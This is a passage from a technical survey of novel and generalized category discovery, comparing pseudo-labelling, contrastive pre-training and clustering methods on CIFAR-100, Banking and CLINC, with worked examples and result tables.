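The encoder is first trained without labels, by predicting how far an image has been rotated. The labeled data is then used to train a classifier for the known classes and adjust the last part of the encoder. To compare unlabeled images, the method finds the five dimensions of each image's embedding with the largest values. It marks two images as "same" if they share the same five dimensions, in any order. Otherwise it marks them as "different", even if four of the five match. Han, Rebuffi and colleagues consider this more robust than comparing the vectors directly.

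Two images will rarely match under this rule by chance, because a ResNet-18 embedding has 512 dimensions and therefore nearly 290 billion possible sets of five. The rule works for new classes only to the extent that they share features with the known ones. If one dimension responds to wheels and another to windows, two trucks may have high values in both dimensions even though "truck" was never a label.

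A new output layer, with one output per new class, trains on these pairs with the binary cross-entropy from the 2019 paper. The full loss is

L = L_CE + L_BCE + ω(t) L_MSE.

L_CE is the cross-entropy on the labeled images, and L_BCE is the pair loss. L_MSE penalizes different predictions for an image and an altered copy of it, with a weight ω(t) that grows during training. Han, Rebuffi and colleagues include L_MSE because the pair labels are a "moving target". These labels come from the encoder, which changes during training, so a pair can be labeled "same" in one pass and "different" in the next.

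They removed one part at a time and measured accuracy on the new classes (5 in CIFAR-10, 20 in CIFAR-100 and 5 in SVHN).

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.4 | 73.2 | 95.0 |
| Without pre-training on rotations | 89.4 | 67.4 | 72.9 |
| Without the consistency term | 82.6 | 61.8 | 61.3 |
| Without the loss on labeled images | 84.7 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Without the pair loss | 26.2 | 6.6 | 24.5 |

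The fourth row shows most directly how much the labels help. Leaving them out of the joint training lowers the score by 6 points on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-100 and 35 on SVHN. The large drops in the last row are less informative because the output layer for the new classes has almost nothing to learn from in that setting, and the scores are close to chance.

Training the encoder on its own pair labels is risky because the labels change as the encoder learns, and an early mistake can alter the embedding in a way that makes the same mistake more likely later. Without the consistency term, CIFAR-10 results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 0.5 for the full method. The consistency term makes the pair labels more stable, but it doesn't ensure that they are correct.

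An improved version, usually called RankStats+, extends the known-class classifier with outputs for the new classes and trains these on the method's own predictions. It raised the CIFAR-100 score from 73.2% to 75.2%. *AutoNovel* (2021) presents the same approach under a new name and also reports promising results for clustering with no labeled classes.

DualRS tried to make the pseudo-labels more reliable. According to Troisemaine and colleagues, it compares both whole images and their parts, because whole images alone produce too many false matches and parts alone produce too few true ones. It scored 75.3% on the same 20 classes, practically the same as RankStats+.

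OpenMix did much better, at 87.2%. It blends a labeled image with an unlabeled one and blends their labels in the same proportion. If a mixture is 60% labeled dog and 40% unlabeled image with the pseudo-label "new class 4", the target is 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for new class 4. If the pseudo-label is wrong, only 40% of the target is wrong. The unlabeled images that the method classifies most confidently then serve as anchors for further mixtures. OpenMix relies partly on the pure setting, where the labeled and unlabeled images share no classes.

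### One classifier with balanced pseudo-labels

*A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery* (Fini, Sangineto and colleagues, 2021) presents UNO, which trains a single classifier over the known and new classes with cross-entropy alone. This removes the pair comparisons and most of the separate losses. UNO uses the same loss with swapped pseudo-labels that the end-to-end method for generalized intent discovery applies to text, but it creates the two versions of each image by cropping and changing colors.

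When the outputs for known and new classes are joined, the probabilities of all classes have to sum to 1, so raising the probability of a new class for an unlabeled image lowers the probabilities of the known ones. The network therefore has to learn what distinguishes new classes from known ones, as well as from each other. Fini and colleagues compared joined outputs with separate probabilities for the two groups. On CIFAR-10 test images that could belong to any of the ten classes, accuracy on known classes was 93.5% with joined outputs and 48.5% without. On CIFAR-100 with 50 new classes, joining the outputs raised new-class accuracy from 44.5% to 52.0%, even though the test allowed only new classes as answers for new-class images.

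UNO also trains extra output layers with three times as many clusters as there are new classes, and discards them after training. These finer groups seem to make the embedding more detailed, and added about 2 points on the same test.

UNO gets its pseudo-labels by solving the same equal-shares maximization as the end-to-end text method, using the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. The algorithm starts from a matrix with a row for each example and a column for each cluster. Each entry is exp(score/ε), where ε is the small weight on the entropy. The algorithm then alternates between scaling the columns so that every cluster has the same total and scaling the rows so that each example's probabilities sum to 1.

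In an example with two clusters, four queries from the bank's log are all more likely to belong to cluster 1, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each cell of the table gives the values for cluster 1 and cluster 2.

| | Start | Columns scaled | Rows scaled | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Query B | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.55, 0.45 |
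| Query C | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.60 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.41, 0.59 |
| Query D | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.31, 0.69 |
| Total | 3.00, 1.00 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.09, 1.91 | 2.00, 2.00 |

The column totals start at 3 and 1 and should both be 2, so the algorithm multiplies the first column by 2/3 and the second by 2. The rows no longer sum to 1, so it divides each row by its sum, which moves the column totals slightly away from 2. Three rounds of these two steps are enough here, and UNO also uses three. Queries C and D have moved to cluster 2 because they had the lowest starting probabilities for cluster 1. With ε = 0.05, the starting probabilities correspond to score differences of only 0.11, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02, so very small differences can determine which queries the balancing step moves.

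Splitting the four queries evenly is right if two are about failed top-ups and two about vanished money. If all four are about failed top-ups, the algorithm has created two wrong pseudo-labels. UNO's assumption of equal cluster sizes is therefore the first to fail. The problem is less visible on CIFAR-100 because each class has exactly 500 training images. Even there, a batch of 512 images contains about 256 unlabeled ones, or five per new class on average, and the actual number will often be three or seven. Fini and colleagues got their best results by keeping the pseudo-labels as probabilities instead of rounding them, which may reduce the effect of these errors.

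*Self-Cooperation Knowledge Distillation for Novel Class Discovery* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how sensitive UNO can be to the number of clusters. In its experiment, several methods sorted 20 new CIFAR-100 classes into 23 clusters. If all the clusters were the same size, the 20 that stand for classes could hold at most 87% of the images, but UNO's accuracy fell much further, from 90.5% to 71.5%. Deep transfer clustering and RankStats+, which don't force equal-sized clusters, lost only 3 and 4 points. Forced balance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the paper's own method also balances its pseudo-labels and lost only 5.4 points.

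*Mutual Information-guided Knowledge Transfer for Novel Class Discovery* (2022) raises another objection to this kind of training. True labels are a stronger signal than pseudo-labels, so the encoder may learn features that suit the known classes and represent the new ones poorly. The two cross-entropy terms don't guarantee that the known and new classes will share features.

### The same ideas for customer queries

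CDAC+ applies the pairwise approach to text. It starts from BERT and trains on pairs of queries. For two labeled queries, the labels determine whether they match. For other pairs, it compares the cosine similarity of the embeddings with two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold count as "same", those below the lower one count as "different", and the method ignores the rest. The thresholds move toward each other during training, so the method begins with the clearest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. CDAC+ then refines the clusters with sharpened targets, much as deep transfer clustering does.

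Skipping the uncertain pairs should keep out some of the noise that hurt the method of Hsu and colleagues, but it does little against confident mistakes. For example, "My top-up failed" and "my top-up went through but the money is gone" share many words, and if their similarity is above the upper threshold early on, training will pull them even closer together.

After training BERT on the labeled intents, DeepAligned alternates between k-means and training on the resulting pseudo-labels, rather than learning from pairs of examples. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so an intent such as failed top-ups may be cluster 1 in one round and cluster 3 in the next, and the classifier would then have to unlearn what it had just learned. DeepAligned therefore uses the Hungarian algorithm to match new centers to old ones with the smallest total distance, and gives each new cluster the number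 of the old cluster it matches.

This alignment keeps the training signal steady, which is also the purpose of the consistency term in RankStats. The extra rounds seem to help, since the pipeline with DeepAligned beat the one with ordinary k-means in generalized intent discovery. But alignment only makes the cluster numbers agree from round to round, and it can't undo a wrong merge from the first round. The method's weakness, like that of deep transfer clustering, is that its pseudo-labels can reinforce their own errors.

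### Progress on CIFAR-100

Fini and colleagues introduced the split of CIFAR-100 into 50 known and 50 new classes because the usual split, with 80 known and 20 new, had become too easy and, in their view, unrealistic. The table gives percent accuracy on the unlabeled training images when only new classes are allowed as answers. IIC is a 2023 method that adds constraints on how similar the predictions for different images may be, and SCKD comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues.

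| | 20 new classes | 50 new classes |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 56.3 | 28.3 |
| Deep transfer clustering (2019) | 67.3 | 35.9 |
| RankStats+ (2020) | 75.2 | 44.1 |
| UNO, original result (2021) | 85.0 | 52.9 |
| UNO, later result | 90.5 | 62.3 |
| IIC (2023) | 92.4 | 65.8 |
| SCKD (2024) | 92.6 | 68.2 |

Every method does far worse with 50 new classes. There are more groups to separate and fewer labeled classes to learn from, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the drop.

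The two UNO rows differ probably because of training time. The original paper reports 52.9% after 200 passes over the combined data, while Wang, Chen and colleagues list 62.3%. A later version of UNO used 500 passes, and when Wang, Chen and colleagues trained for 500 passes without the new parts of their method, they got 62.6%. If training time explains the difference, longer training gained about as much as the step from RankStats+ to UNO, and comparing SCKD with the original UNO would greatly exaggerate the value of the newer idea.

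SCKD's own contribution is thus closer to 6 points. It uses labeled images as reference points for the new classes. The output layer for new classes also scores labeled images, although none of them belong to those classes. For each unlabeled image, SCKD adds up these scores, weighted by how similar each labeled image is to the unlabeled one, and trains the unlabeled image's prediction toward the result. If two unlabeled trucks both resemble the same labeled buses and tractors, they receive similar targets. A corresponding loss does the reverse, using unlabeled images to help with the known classes.

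Either loss alone brought accuracy to about 66%, and using both brought it to 68.2%. Surprisingly, the loss aimed at the known classes helped the new classes slightly more than the loss aimed at the new classes did. Wang, Chen and colleagues think this is because both output layers share an encoder. On Stanford Cars and CUB, where they froze most of the encoder, the loss aimed at the new classes helped more.

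Newer methods aren't always designed to score higher. *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (2026) reports an NMI of 79.0 on CIFAR-100 with 20 new classes, compared with 87.5 for SCKD, although the two scores may be based on different images.

*Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles* (2025) uses no labels and reports 88.1% on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, much higher than 68.2%. The gap doesn't show that labeled classes are useless, because a fair test would need the same encoder on both sides, and the methods in the table use a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-100. But 68.2% understates how well a system can now group these images.

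## Why contrastive pre-training affects transfer

Most of the methods described so far train an encoder on the known classes before clustering. On Banking, the encoder with the sharpest known classes (members of each class close together, classes far apart) was the worst of three at grouping new intents with k-means, even though sharp classes are a natural aim for this training.

In work on customer queries, "pre-training" usually means this training on labeled intents, which starts from BERT. In work on images, it usually means the earlier training of the backbone on a large collection of photographs.

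### Three contrastive losses

A contrastive loss compares one example, called the anchor, with the other examples in its batch. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity, usually cosine, between the embeddings of examples i and j. The temperature τ is a constant, and lowering it gives more weight to the most similar examples.

The self-supervised contrastive loss uses no labels. It makes an altered copy i′ of each example, by dropout for text or by cropping for images, and treats that copy as the anchor's only match:

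ℓ_self(i) = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ′/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ].

The denominator sums over everything else in the batch, so the loss pushes the anchor away from all other examples, including those of its own class. This spreads each class out.

The supervised contrastive loss treats every example with the anchor's label as a match. If P(i) is the set of those examples, the loss is

ℓ_sup(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{j∈P(i)} log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ].

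This shrinks each class and moves the classes apart.

The nearest-neighbor contrastive loss keeps only the K members of P(i) that are closest to the anchor, a set written here as N_K(i). With D(i) as the examples of other classes, the loss is

ℓ_nn(i) = −(1/K) Σ_{j∈N_K(i)} log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) + Σ_{k∈D(i)} exp(sᵢₖ/τ)) ].

The loss also moves classes apart. But its formula leaves out the more distant members of the anchor's own class, so it neither pulls them in nor pushes them away, and the class can keep much of its spread.

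Suppose the anchor is the query "I lost my card", and τ is 0.5. The table uses invented similarities and shows how strongly each loss pulls or pushes on each pair. (The numbers are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the similarity, without the common factor 1/τ.)

| Compared with | Similarity | Self-supervised | Supervised | Nearest-neighbor, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy of the anchor | 0.95 | pull 0.61 | not used | not used |
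| "My card is missing" (same intent) | 0.80 | push 0.29 | pull 0.03 | pull 0.40 |
| "I left my card on the train" (same intent) | 0.40 | push 0.13 | pull 0.29 | none |
| "My card was declined" (other intent) | 0.60 | push 0.19 | push 0.32 | push 0.40 |

The self-supervised loss pushes "My card is missing" away from the anchor most strongly, even though the two mean the same thing. The supervised loss pulls most strongly on the query about the train because it is the least typical member of the class. This loss keeps pulling atypical queries closer to the rest of their class as long as any remain.

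### How far a class can collapse

With nothing to counteract it, the supervised contrastive loss maps all examples of a class to a single point, an effect called class collapse. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) relates class collapse to neural collapse, the same effect in networks trained with cross-entropy for long enough.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out when it happens. They consider m classes with n examples each, embeddings of length 1, and the mixed loss

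(1 − α) L_sup + α L_self.

With α = 0, the best embeddings put each class at one point and space the m points evenly. With α = 1, they space all mn examples evenly, so the classes leave no trace. For values in between, Lee and colleagues prove that the best embeddings always lie on a path between these two arrangements. They also prove that

average within-class variance + between-class variance ≤ 1,

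and that the best embeddings reach this limit. At that point, a class can gain spread only if the classes lose separation.

Collapse occurs when α is at or below a certain threshold. For large n, the threshold is about

m / (m − 1 + exp(m / ((m − 1)τ))).

With ten classes, the formula gives 0.55 at τ = 0.5 and 0.80 at τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.1, a common choice for images, the value is close to zero, so a small self-supervised share is enough to prevent total collapse. The Banking experiments below use τ = 0.5 and 62 known intents, which gives 0.90. The proof assumes embeddings with at least mn − 1 dimensions, far more than real encoders have, but the predicted variances matched experiments on CIFAR-10 with 128 dimensions.

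Lee and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 with different values of α and tested it on 11 other image datasets using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with labels on frozen embeddings. Average accuracy was highest with a moderate spread, at 69.1% for α = 0.5. It was 68.0% at α = 0, where the classes had nearly collapsed, and 63.1% at α = 1, where training ignored the labels.

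Clustering is a harsher test of embeddings than linear probing. A linear probe is trained with labels for the new classes, so it can amplify a small but useful difference between embeddings. K-means uses the distances unchanged, so larger differences can obscure the useful one. Vaze and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. The two models' linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet were only about 3 points apart, but k-means on CIFAR-100 scored 34.0% with the ResNet and 52.0% with the transformer. Collapse could therefore reduce class-discovery accuracy by much more than one point.

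### Sharper known classes on Banking

Mou and colleagues measured that drawback more directly. They trained BERT on 62 Banking intents in three ways and treated the other 15 as new. For the within-class distance, they averaged 1 minus the cosine similarity between each query and the center of its intent. For the between-class distance, they compared each center with the three nearest other centers. They measured both distances on the known intents and the accuracies on the new ones.

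| Training on known intents | Within-class distance | Between-class distance | K-means on frozen embeddings (%) | Contrastive clustering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 33.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.04 | 0.24 | 58.1 | 67.7 |
| Cross-entropy + supervised contrastive | 0.01 | 0.68 | 51.7 | 69.6 |
| Cross-entropy + nearest-neighbor contrastive | 0.10 | 0.43 | 63.6 | 71.1 |

Among the three pre-training losses, those that separate the known classes more sharply transfer worse. The ratio of between-class to within-class distance is 68 for the supervised contrastive loss, 6 for cross-entropy, and about 4 for the nearest-neighbor loss. K-means accuracy is highest for the nearest-neighbor loss and lowest for the supervised contrastive loss.

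The likely reason is that the supervised loss trains the encoder to discard whatever varies within a known class. For example, labeled queries about lost cards may differ in whether the customer has any idea where the card is. This detail is irrelevant for recognizing the lost-card intent, so the loss favors an encoder that discards it. But the same detail separates a lost card from one that has been found. *A Study of the Generalizability of Self-Supervised Representations* (2021) makes a similar point about cross-entropy, which also loses information unique to individual examples.

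*Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring* (2021) proposed a remedy based on nearest neighbors, for image models. Each example only has to share a class with most of its nearest neighbors, so a class can form several clusters instead of one. For example, lost-card queries could split into "left it somewhere" and "no idea where it is", and the encoder would keep the feature that distinguishes them.

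Still, three encoders can't show that within-class spread alone decides transfer. The nearest-neighbor loss also gives more distance between classes than cross-entropy does, and either change could help. (Both distances can grow together because cross-entropy embeddings presumably fall short of the limit that Lee and colleagues derived.)

The evidence comparing the two contrastive losses is stronger. With k-means on frozen embeddings, the nearest-neighbor loss beat the supervised one by 12 to 22 points in all five tests on Banking, CLINC and HWU64. After contrastive clustering, its lead was only 0.5 to 2.9 points. So the choice of contrastive loss matters much less if training continues on the new queries than if the encoder stays frozen.

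The number of neighbors also had a modest effect. With contrastive clustering, accuracy was 71.0% for K = 1 and 71.1% for K = 3, then fell steadily to 68.2% for K = 9. Mou and colleagues say that K = 1 loses the label information, but the formula still uses labels to choose which examples to push away, which may be why K = 1 did so well. The K = 9 result is odd because a larger K makes the loss more like the supervised one, which scored higher, at 69.6%. Differences of about a point in these experiments shouldn't carry much weight.

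### Collapse helps detection

A bank that filters its log before clustering may benefit from collapsed classes, because an unfamiliar query is more likely to fall outside the known intents if they occupy very small regions.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied this conflict by training networks on ImageNet-100 and testing them on eight other image datasets. Across the layers of one VGG17 network, stronger collapse was associated with better detection of unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77) and worse transfer to their classes (correlation −0.60).

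They therefore built a network with a separate part for each job. The encoder's loss includes the penalty

−(1/N) Σₙ log minᵢ≠ₙ ‖zₙ − zᵢ‖,

where the z are embeddings scaled to length 1. The penalty grows without limit as two embeddings meet, so it works against collapse. After the encoder comes a projector, two layers with fixed weights that encourage collapse. In VGG17, a classifier trained on the encoder's output misclassified 41.9% of images from the new datasets, compared with 66.4% for the projector's output. For detection, the projector was better. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the projector let through 65.1% of unfamiliar ones and the encoder 87.6%.

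Collapse may not explain all of this. Replacing batch normalization, which rescales features using statistics from the whole batch, with a method that treats each image separately cut VGG17's transfer error from 52.0% to 41.9%. The replacement also reduced collapse, but it changes other things too. On a small vision transformer, the full method had a transfer error of 52.6%, barely better than a standard network's 52.7%. The results come from classifiers trained with labels on the new classes, so they are only indirect evidence about clustering. Even so, they suggest that the best embedding for a bank's detector may not be the best one for sorting what the detector finds.

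### DKT and the reversed order

The supervised contrastive loss outperforms plain cross-entropy when followed by contrastive clustering, although it was 6.4 points behind with k-means. The contrastive clustering method comes from DKT, which Mou, He and colleagues (2022) designed in *Disentangled Knowledge Transfer for OOD Intent Discovery with Unified Contrastive Learning* so that training on known intents and clustering new ones would use similar objectives.

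DKT adds two small networks, called heads, on top of BERT. Each head has one loss for labeled queries and a related loss for unlabeled ones.

| Head | Training on known intents | Clustering new intents |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-level | supervised contrastive loss | self-supervised contrastive loss |
| Cluster-level | cross-entropy | cluster-level contrastive loss |

The cluster-level contrastive loss compares clusters instead of queries. For a batch of N queries and C clusters, the head produces an N × C table of scores. Column c shows how strongly each query belongs to cluster c. Dropout produces a second version of the table, and the loss treats the two versions of a column as a match and all other columns as non-matches. The loss is lower when clusters keep the same members despite slight changes to the network and have few members in common. A further term prevents the network from putting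 nearly all queries in one cluster. DKT assigns each query to its highest-scoring cluster, so it doesn't need k-means.

Mou and colleagues don't explain why the order reverses, but their experimental design suggests two plausible reasons. One is that the detail lost in collapse can be recovered. They freeze all but the last of BERT's 12 layers, so training on known intents can suppress a detail only in that last layer and the heads, while the layers below retain it. K-means clusters the collapsed output directly, whereas the clustering stage retrains the last layer with a loss that pushes queries apart.

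The other reason is that the supervised contrastive loss trains the instance-level head for a task very similar to the one it performs during clustering. Cross-entropy alone does not prepare the head for that task.

DKT's results on CLINC with 10% new intents fit the second explanation. The full method scored 97.8%, compared with 92.3% without the supervised contrastive loss and 95.2% without cross-entropy. Removing the self-supervised loss or the cluster-level loss from the clustering stage lowered the score to 90.9% and 90.4%, respectively. A version with one shared head instead of two scored 95.1%. But these tests remove only one loss at a time, so they don't show whether the supervised loss helps because of the match. A direct test would also remove the self-supervised loss from the clustering stage and check whether cross-entropy alone regains its lead.

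The reversal is also small. Banking's test set has 600 queries with new intents in this experiment, so the supervised loss's 1.9-point lead after clustering is about 11 queries. It is safer to conclude that further training removes the supervised loss's disadvantage than that it gives that loss a real advantage.

Deng and colleagues instead criticize DKT for not using the labeled queries once clustering begins, which means it can't use them to correct the embedding at that stage. Their own method keeps both labeled and unlabeled data in training.

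### How KCOD clusters new intents

In *Watch the Neighbors*, Mou and colleagues propose KCOD, which combines the nearest-neighbor loss with a revised version of DKT's clustering stage. KCOD keeps the two heads and the cluster-level loss but changes the loss on the instance-level head.

The change addresses a conflict in DKT. Clustering should bring queries with the same intent together, but the self-supervised loss pushes them apart. With 15 new intents and a batch of 400 queries in two versions each, every example has about 50 false negatives, which are examples with the same intent that the loss treats as non-matches. During DKT's training, the silhouette coefficient, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are, rose and then fell. Mou and colleagues attribute the fall to this conflict.

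KCOD first removes likely false negatives. If the dot product of two queries' outputs from the cluster-level head is above 0.7, it treats them as having the same intent and stops pushing them apart. From the remaining examples, it keeps the 400 nearest to the anchor as hard negatives, since these are the most likely to be confused with the anchor's intent. The loss has the same form as the self-supervised one, but its denominator includes only the altered copy and these hard negatives.

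The argument for dropping the easy negatives comes from the gradient. For a negative example j,

∂ℓ/∂sᵢⱼ = (1/τ) · exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ).

Removing examples makes the sum in the denominator smaller, so each remaining negative receives a stronger push. But the effect is limited at these settings. If the filter works perfectly, about 750 true negatives remain, and KCOD keeps 400 of them. The ones it discards are the least similar and contribute the least to the sum, so the push on each remaining one less than doubles.

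The new clustering stage raised accuracy on Banking from 71.1% to 73.1% with the same nearest-neighbor pre-training. The improvement was much larger for some intents. DKT put 55% of the queries about getting a spare card into the cluster for queries about where cards are accepted, while KCOD put none there.

Most of the benefit of further training seems to come from the cluster-level head. Mou and colleagues got 69.5% accuracy without the instance-level head. When they instead removed the cluster-level head, trained with the instance-level loss and then ran k-means, accuracy was 63.5%, almost the same as the 63.6% from k-means on the frozen embeddings before any training on new queries.

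The filter relies on pseudo-labels, which can be wrong. If the cluster-level head confuses two intents, the instance-level loss stops separating them. A lower threshold makes this more likely, but KCOD beat DKT at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, so the threshold doesn't need to be set very precisely.

### More new intents and fewer labeled ones

Accuracy falls as the share of new intents rises. The table gives accuracy in percent when the system knows the true number of new intents. (A slightly wrong number costs KCOD a few points.)

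| | 10% new | 20% new | 30% new |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCOD on Banking | 86.7 | 73.1 | 71.1 |
| DKT on Banking | 84.7 | 69.6 | 66.5 |
| DKT on CLINC | 97.8 | 96.9 | 95.0 |
| DKT on CLINC, no training on known intents | 74.2 | 57.6 | 50.1 |

As on CIFAR-100, there are fewer labeled classes to learn from and more new ones to separate. Here the last row of the table shows the effect of the second change alone, because DKT uses no labels there. Accuracy falls by 24 points as the number of new intents grows from 15 to 45. With labels, it falls by less than 3 points, even though there are fewer labeled classes.

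Labels offset much less of the difficulty on Banking, which is more fine-grained. Most of the drop for both methods comes between 10% and 20%. Neither the number of labeled intents nor the number of new ones changes abruptly there, so the size of the drop may depend partly on which intents the experimenters happened to hide. KCOD's lead over DKT grows from 2.0 to 3.5 and then 4.6 points, which fits the idea that preserving detail matters more when there are more similar intents to separate.

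### Self-supervised backbones and fine-tuning for images

For images, the pre-trained backbone already captures much of the useful detail. DINO, which many discovery methods use, trains a vision transformer to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Because it uses no class labels, its training objective doesn't explicitly push different images of the same class toward a single representation.

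Vaze and colleagues chose DINO partly because a backbone trained on ImageNet's labels would already have been trained on labels for some of the "new" classes in their tests. DINO's embeddings also work well for finding similar images, which suggests they will cluster naturally. Different parts of the network attend to different parts of an object, such as a bird's beak or a car's headlights, which also help distinguish unlabeled species or car models.

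They then fine-tune the last block of the transformer with both self-supervised and supervised contrastive losses:

L = (1 − λ) Σ_{all images} ℓ_self + λ Σ_{labeled images} ℓ_sup,

with λ = 0.35. The self-supervised part covers labeled and unlabeled images alike, and the supervised part steers the embedding toward the kind of classes that the labels describe. Vaze and colleagues use no cross-entropy, to avoid the overfitting they saw in UNO+ and RankStats+.

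The table shows what each part contributes in the mixed setting, as accuracy in percent with ordinary k-means.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 known | CIFAR-100 new | Herbarium 19 known | Herbarium 19 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 50.8 | 12.9 | 12.8 |
| Self-supervised only | 54.1 | 53.7 | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| Supervised only | 72.2 | 35.0 | 22.7 | 15.4 |
| Both | 78.3 | 56.6 | 32.1 | 26.9 |

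On CIFAR-100, the supervised loss alone raised accuracy on known classes by 20 points and lowered it on new classes by almost 16. Adding the self-supervised loss more than reversed that drop and also raised accuracy on known classes. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' advice to mix the two losses.

On Herbarium 19, however, accuracy on new classes rose slightly with the supervised loss alone. DINO's embeddings barely separate the plant species before this training, so there was little separation for it to damage.

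Within-class collapse may not fully explain the drop on CIFAR-100. In the mixed setting, embeddings of images from new classes can also drift into the regions of known classes. *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement* (2026) measured this in SimGCD, a 2023 method that trains a classifier instead of running k-means. On bird species, the known classes supplied most of the gradient during training, and the embeddings of new species moved toward the directions that known species occupied, which made the new species harder to separate. A method could avoid collapse within known classes and still have this problem.

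### What the loss adds and what the backbone adds

Replacing DINO with its successor, DINOv2, raises accuracy substantially without changing the discovery method. The following results, collected by He and colleagues, show percent accuracy on all unlabeled images. "Contrastive fine-tuning" is the full method of Vaze and colleagues, including the modified k-means described earlier.

| | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
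|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive fine-tuning, DINO | 51.3 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning, DINOv2 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 55.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| SimGCD, DINO | 60.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| SimGCD, DINOv2 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 63.9 | 88.5 | 89.9 |

K-means on DINO's embeddings scored 34.3% on CUB without fine-tuning. The method of Vaze and colleagues added 17 points, and switching to DINOv2 added another 21. On CIFAR-100, the method added more than the new backbone did, 21 points compared with 7. Nearly all of the method's gain there came from the two contrastive losses, since the modified k-means added only 2 points.

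DINOv2 was pre-trained on far more images than DINO and with a different training procedure, so comparing them doesn't show how much of DINOv2's gain comes from better data. Separating the two effects would require training the same network with the same procedure on both collections of images. In the Banking experiments, every method starts from the same BERT, so differences in results between the contrastive losses can't come from the backbone's pre-training data.

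A stronger backbone can also change how methods compare. SimGCD leads the older method by 9 points on CUB with DINO, but the lead disappears with DINOv2, and the older method leads 72.3% to 68.3% on new species alone. The choice of method still matters with the stronger backbone. SimGCD keeps a lead of 6 to 11 points on the other four datasets, and HypCD, a later method that embeds images in a curved space suited to hierarchies, beats SimGCD on CUB by 19 points with either backbone, reaching 79.8% with DINO and 90.7% with DINOv2.

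## Clustering when known and new classes are mixed

When the unlabeled data mix known and new classes, the network tends to assign examples of new classes to known ones. It has correct labels for the known classes from the first training step, so it soon recognizes them with high confidence, but it can learn the new classes only from its own early guesses.

A classifier can compare an image's embedding with one vector per class. Early in training, a photograph of a coyote (a new class) might have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the "dog" vector and 0.1 to the still almost random vector that should eventually represent coyotes. At a temperature of 0.1, a softmax over these two gives "dog" a probability of 98%. If the system trains on its own prediction, the coyote's embedding moves toward those of the dogs, and the next prediction gives "dog" an even higher probability.

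Wen, Zhao and Qi (2022), in *Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery*, looked for this bias in two earlier methods by sorting the methods' mistakes according to whether the true and predicted classes were known or new. Both methods, especially UNO+, often assigned new-class images to known classes. Wen, Zhao and Qi's own method, SimGCD, slowly lost accuracy on known classes during training as it gained accuracy on new ones, as did UNO+.

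### Semi-supervised k-means

Vaze and colleagues respond by removing the classifier. They argue that cross-entropy copes badly with wrong labels and that pseudo-labels for new classes are often wrong. After contrastive fine-tuning, they cluster all the embeddings, labeled and unlabeled, with a modified k-means:

1. For each known class, place a center at the mean of its labeled examples.
2. Choose the remaining centers from the unlabeled examples with k-means++, which favors points far from every existing center.
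3. Assign each unlabeled example to its nearest center. Labeled examples always go to the center of their own class.
4. Move each center to the mean of its examples, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

Suppose embeddings are points on a line, with two labeled lost-card queries at 0 and 4 and three unlabeled queries at 1, 5 and 7. The lost-card center starts at 2, the mean of the labeled queries. K-means++ picks an unlabeled point as the second center with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest center, so it picks 7 with probability 25/35, or 71%. If it does, the query at 1 joins the lost cards and the query at 5 joins the new cluster. The centers move to 1.67 and 6. The labeled query at 4 is now closer to the new center, and ordinary k-means would move it there. The modified version keeps it with the lost cards, and the clusters are final.

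Fixing the labeled points helps different classes on different datasets. On Herbarium 19, it raised known-class accuracy from 32.1% to 51.0%, while new-class accuracy stayed at 27%. On CIFAR-100, as described earlier, the new classes gained instead. An unlabeled example can still join a known class by mistake if its embedding is nearest to that class's center.

The method is also slow and memory-intensive on large collections. The k-means++ step needed so much memory on ImageNet-1K that Wen and colleagues had to drop it. On Herbarium 19, assigning the unlabeled images took 2.5 hours, compared with 3.5 minutes for SimGCD.

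### ORCA's margin

ORCA, by Cao, Brbić and Leskovec, keeps the classifier but slows down its learning of known classes. It changes the cross-entropy loss on labeled examples to

ℓ(i) = −log [ exp(s(cᵢ + λū)) / (exp(s(cᵢ + λū)) + Σⱼ exp(s·cᵢⱼ)) ],

where cᵢ is the cosine similarity between example i and the vector of its own class, the cᵢⱼ are its similarities to the other class vectors, and s and λ are constants. The uncertainty ū is the average of 1 minus the highest class probability over the unlabeled examples.

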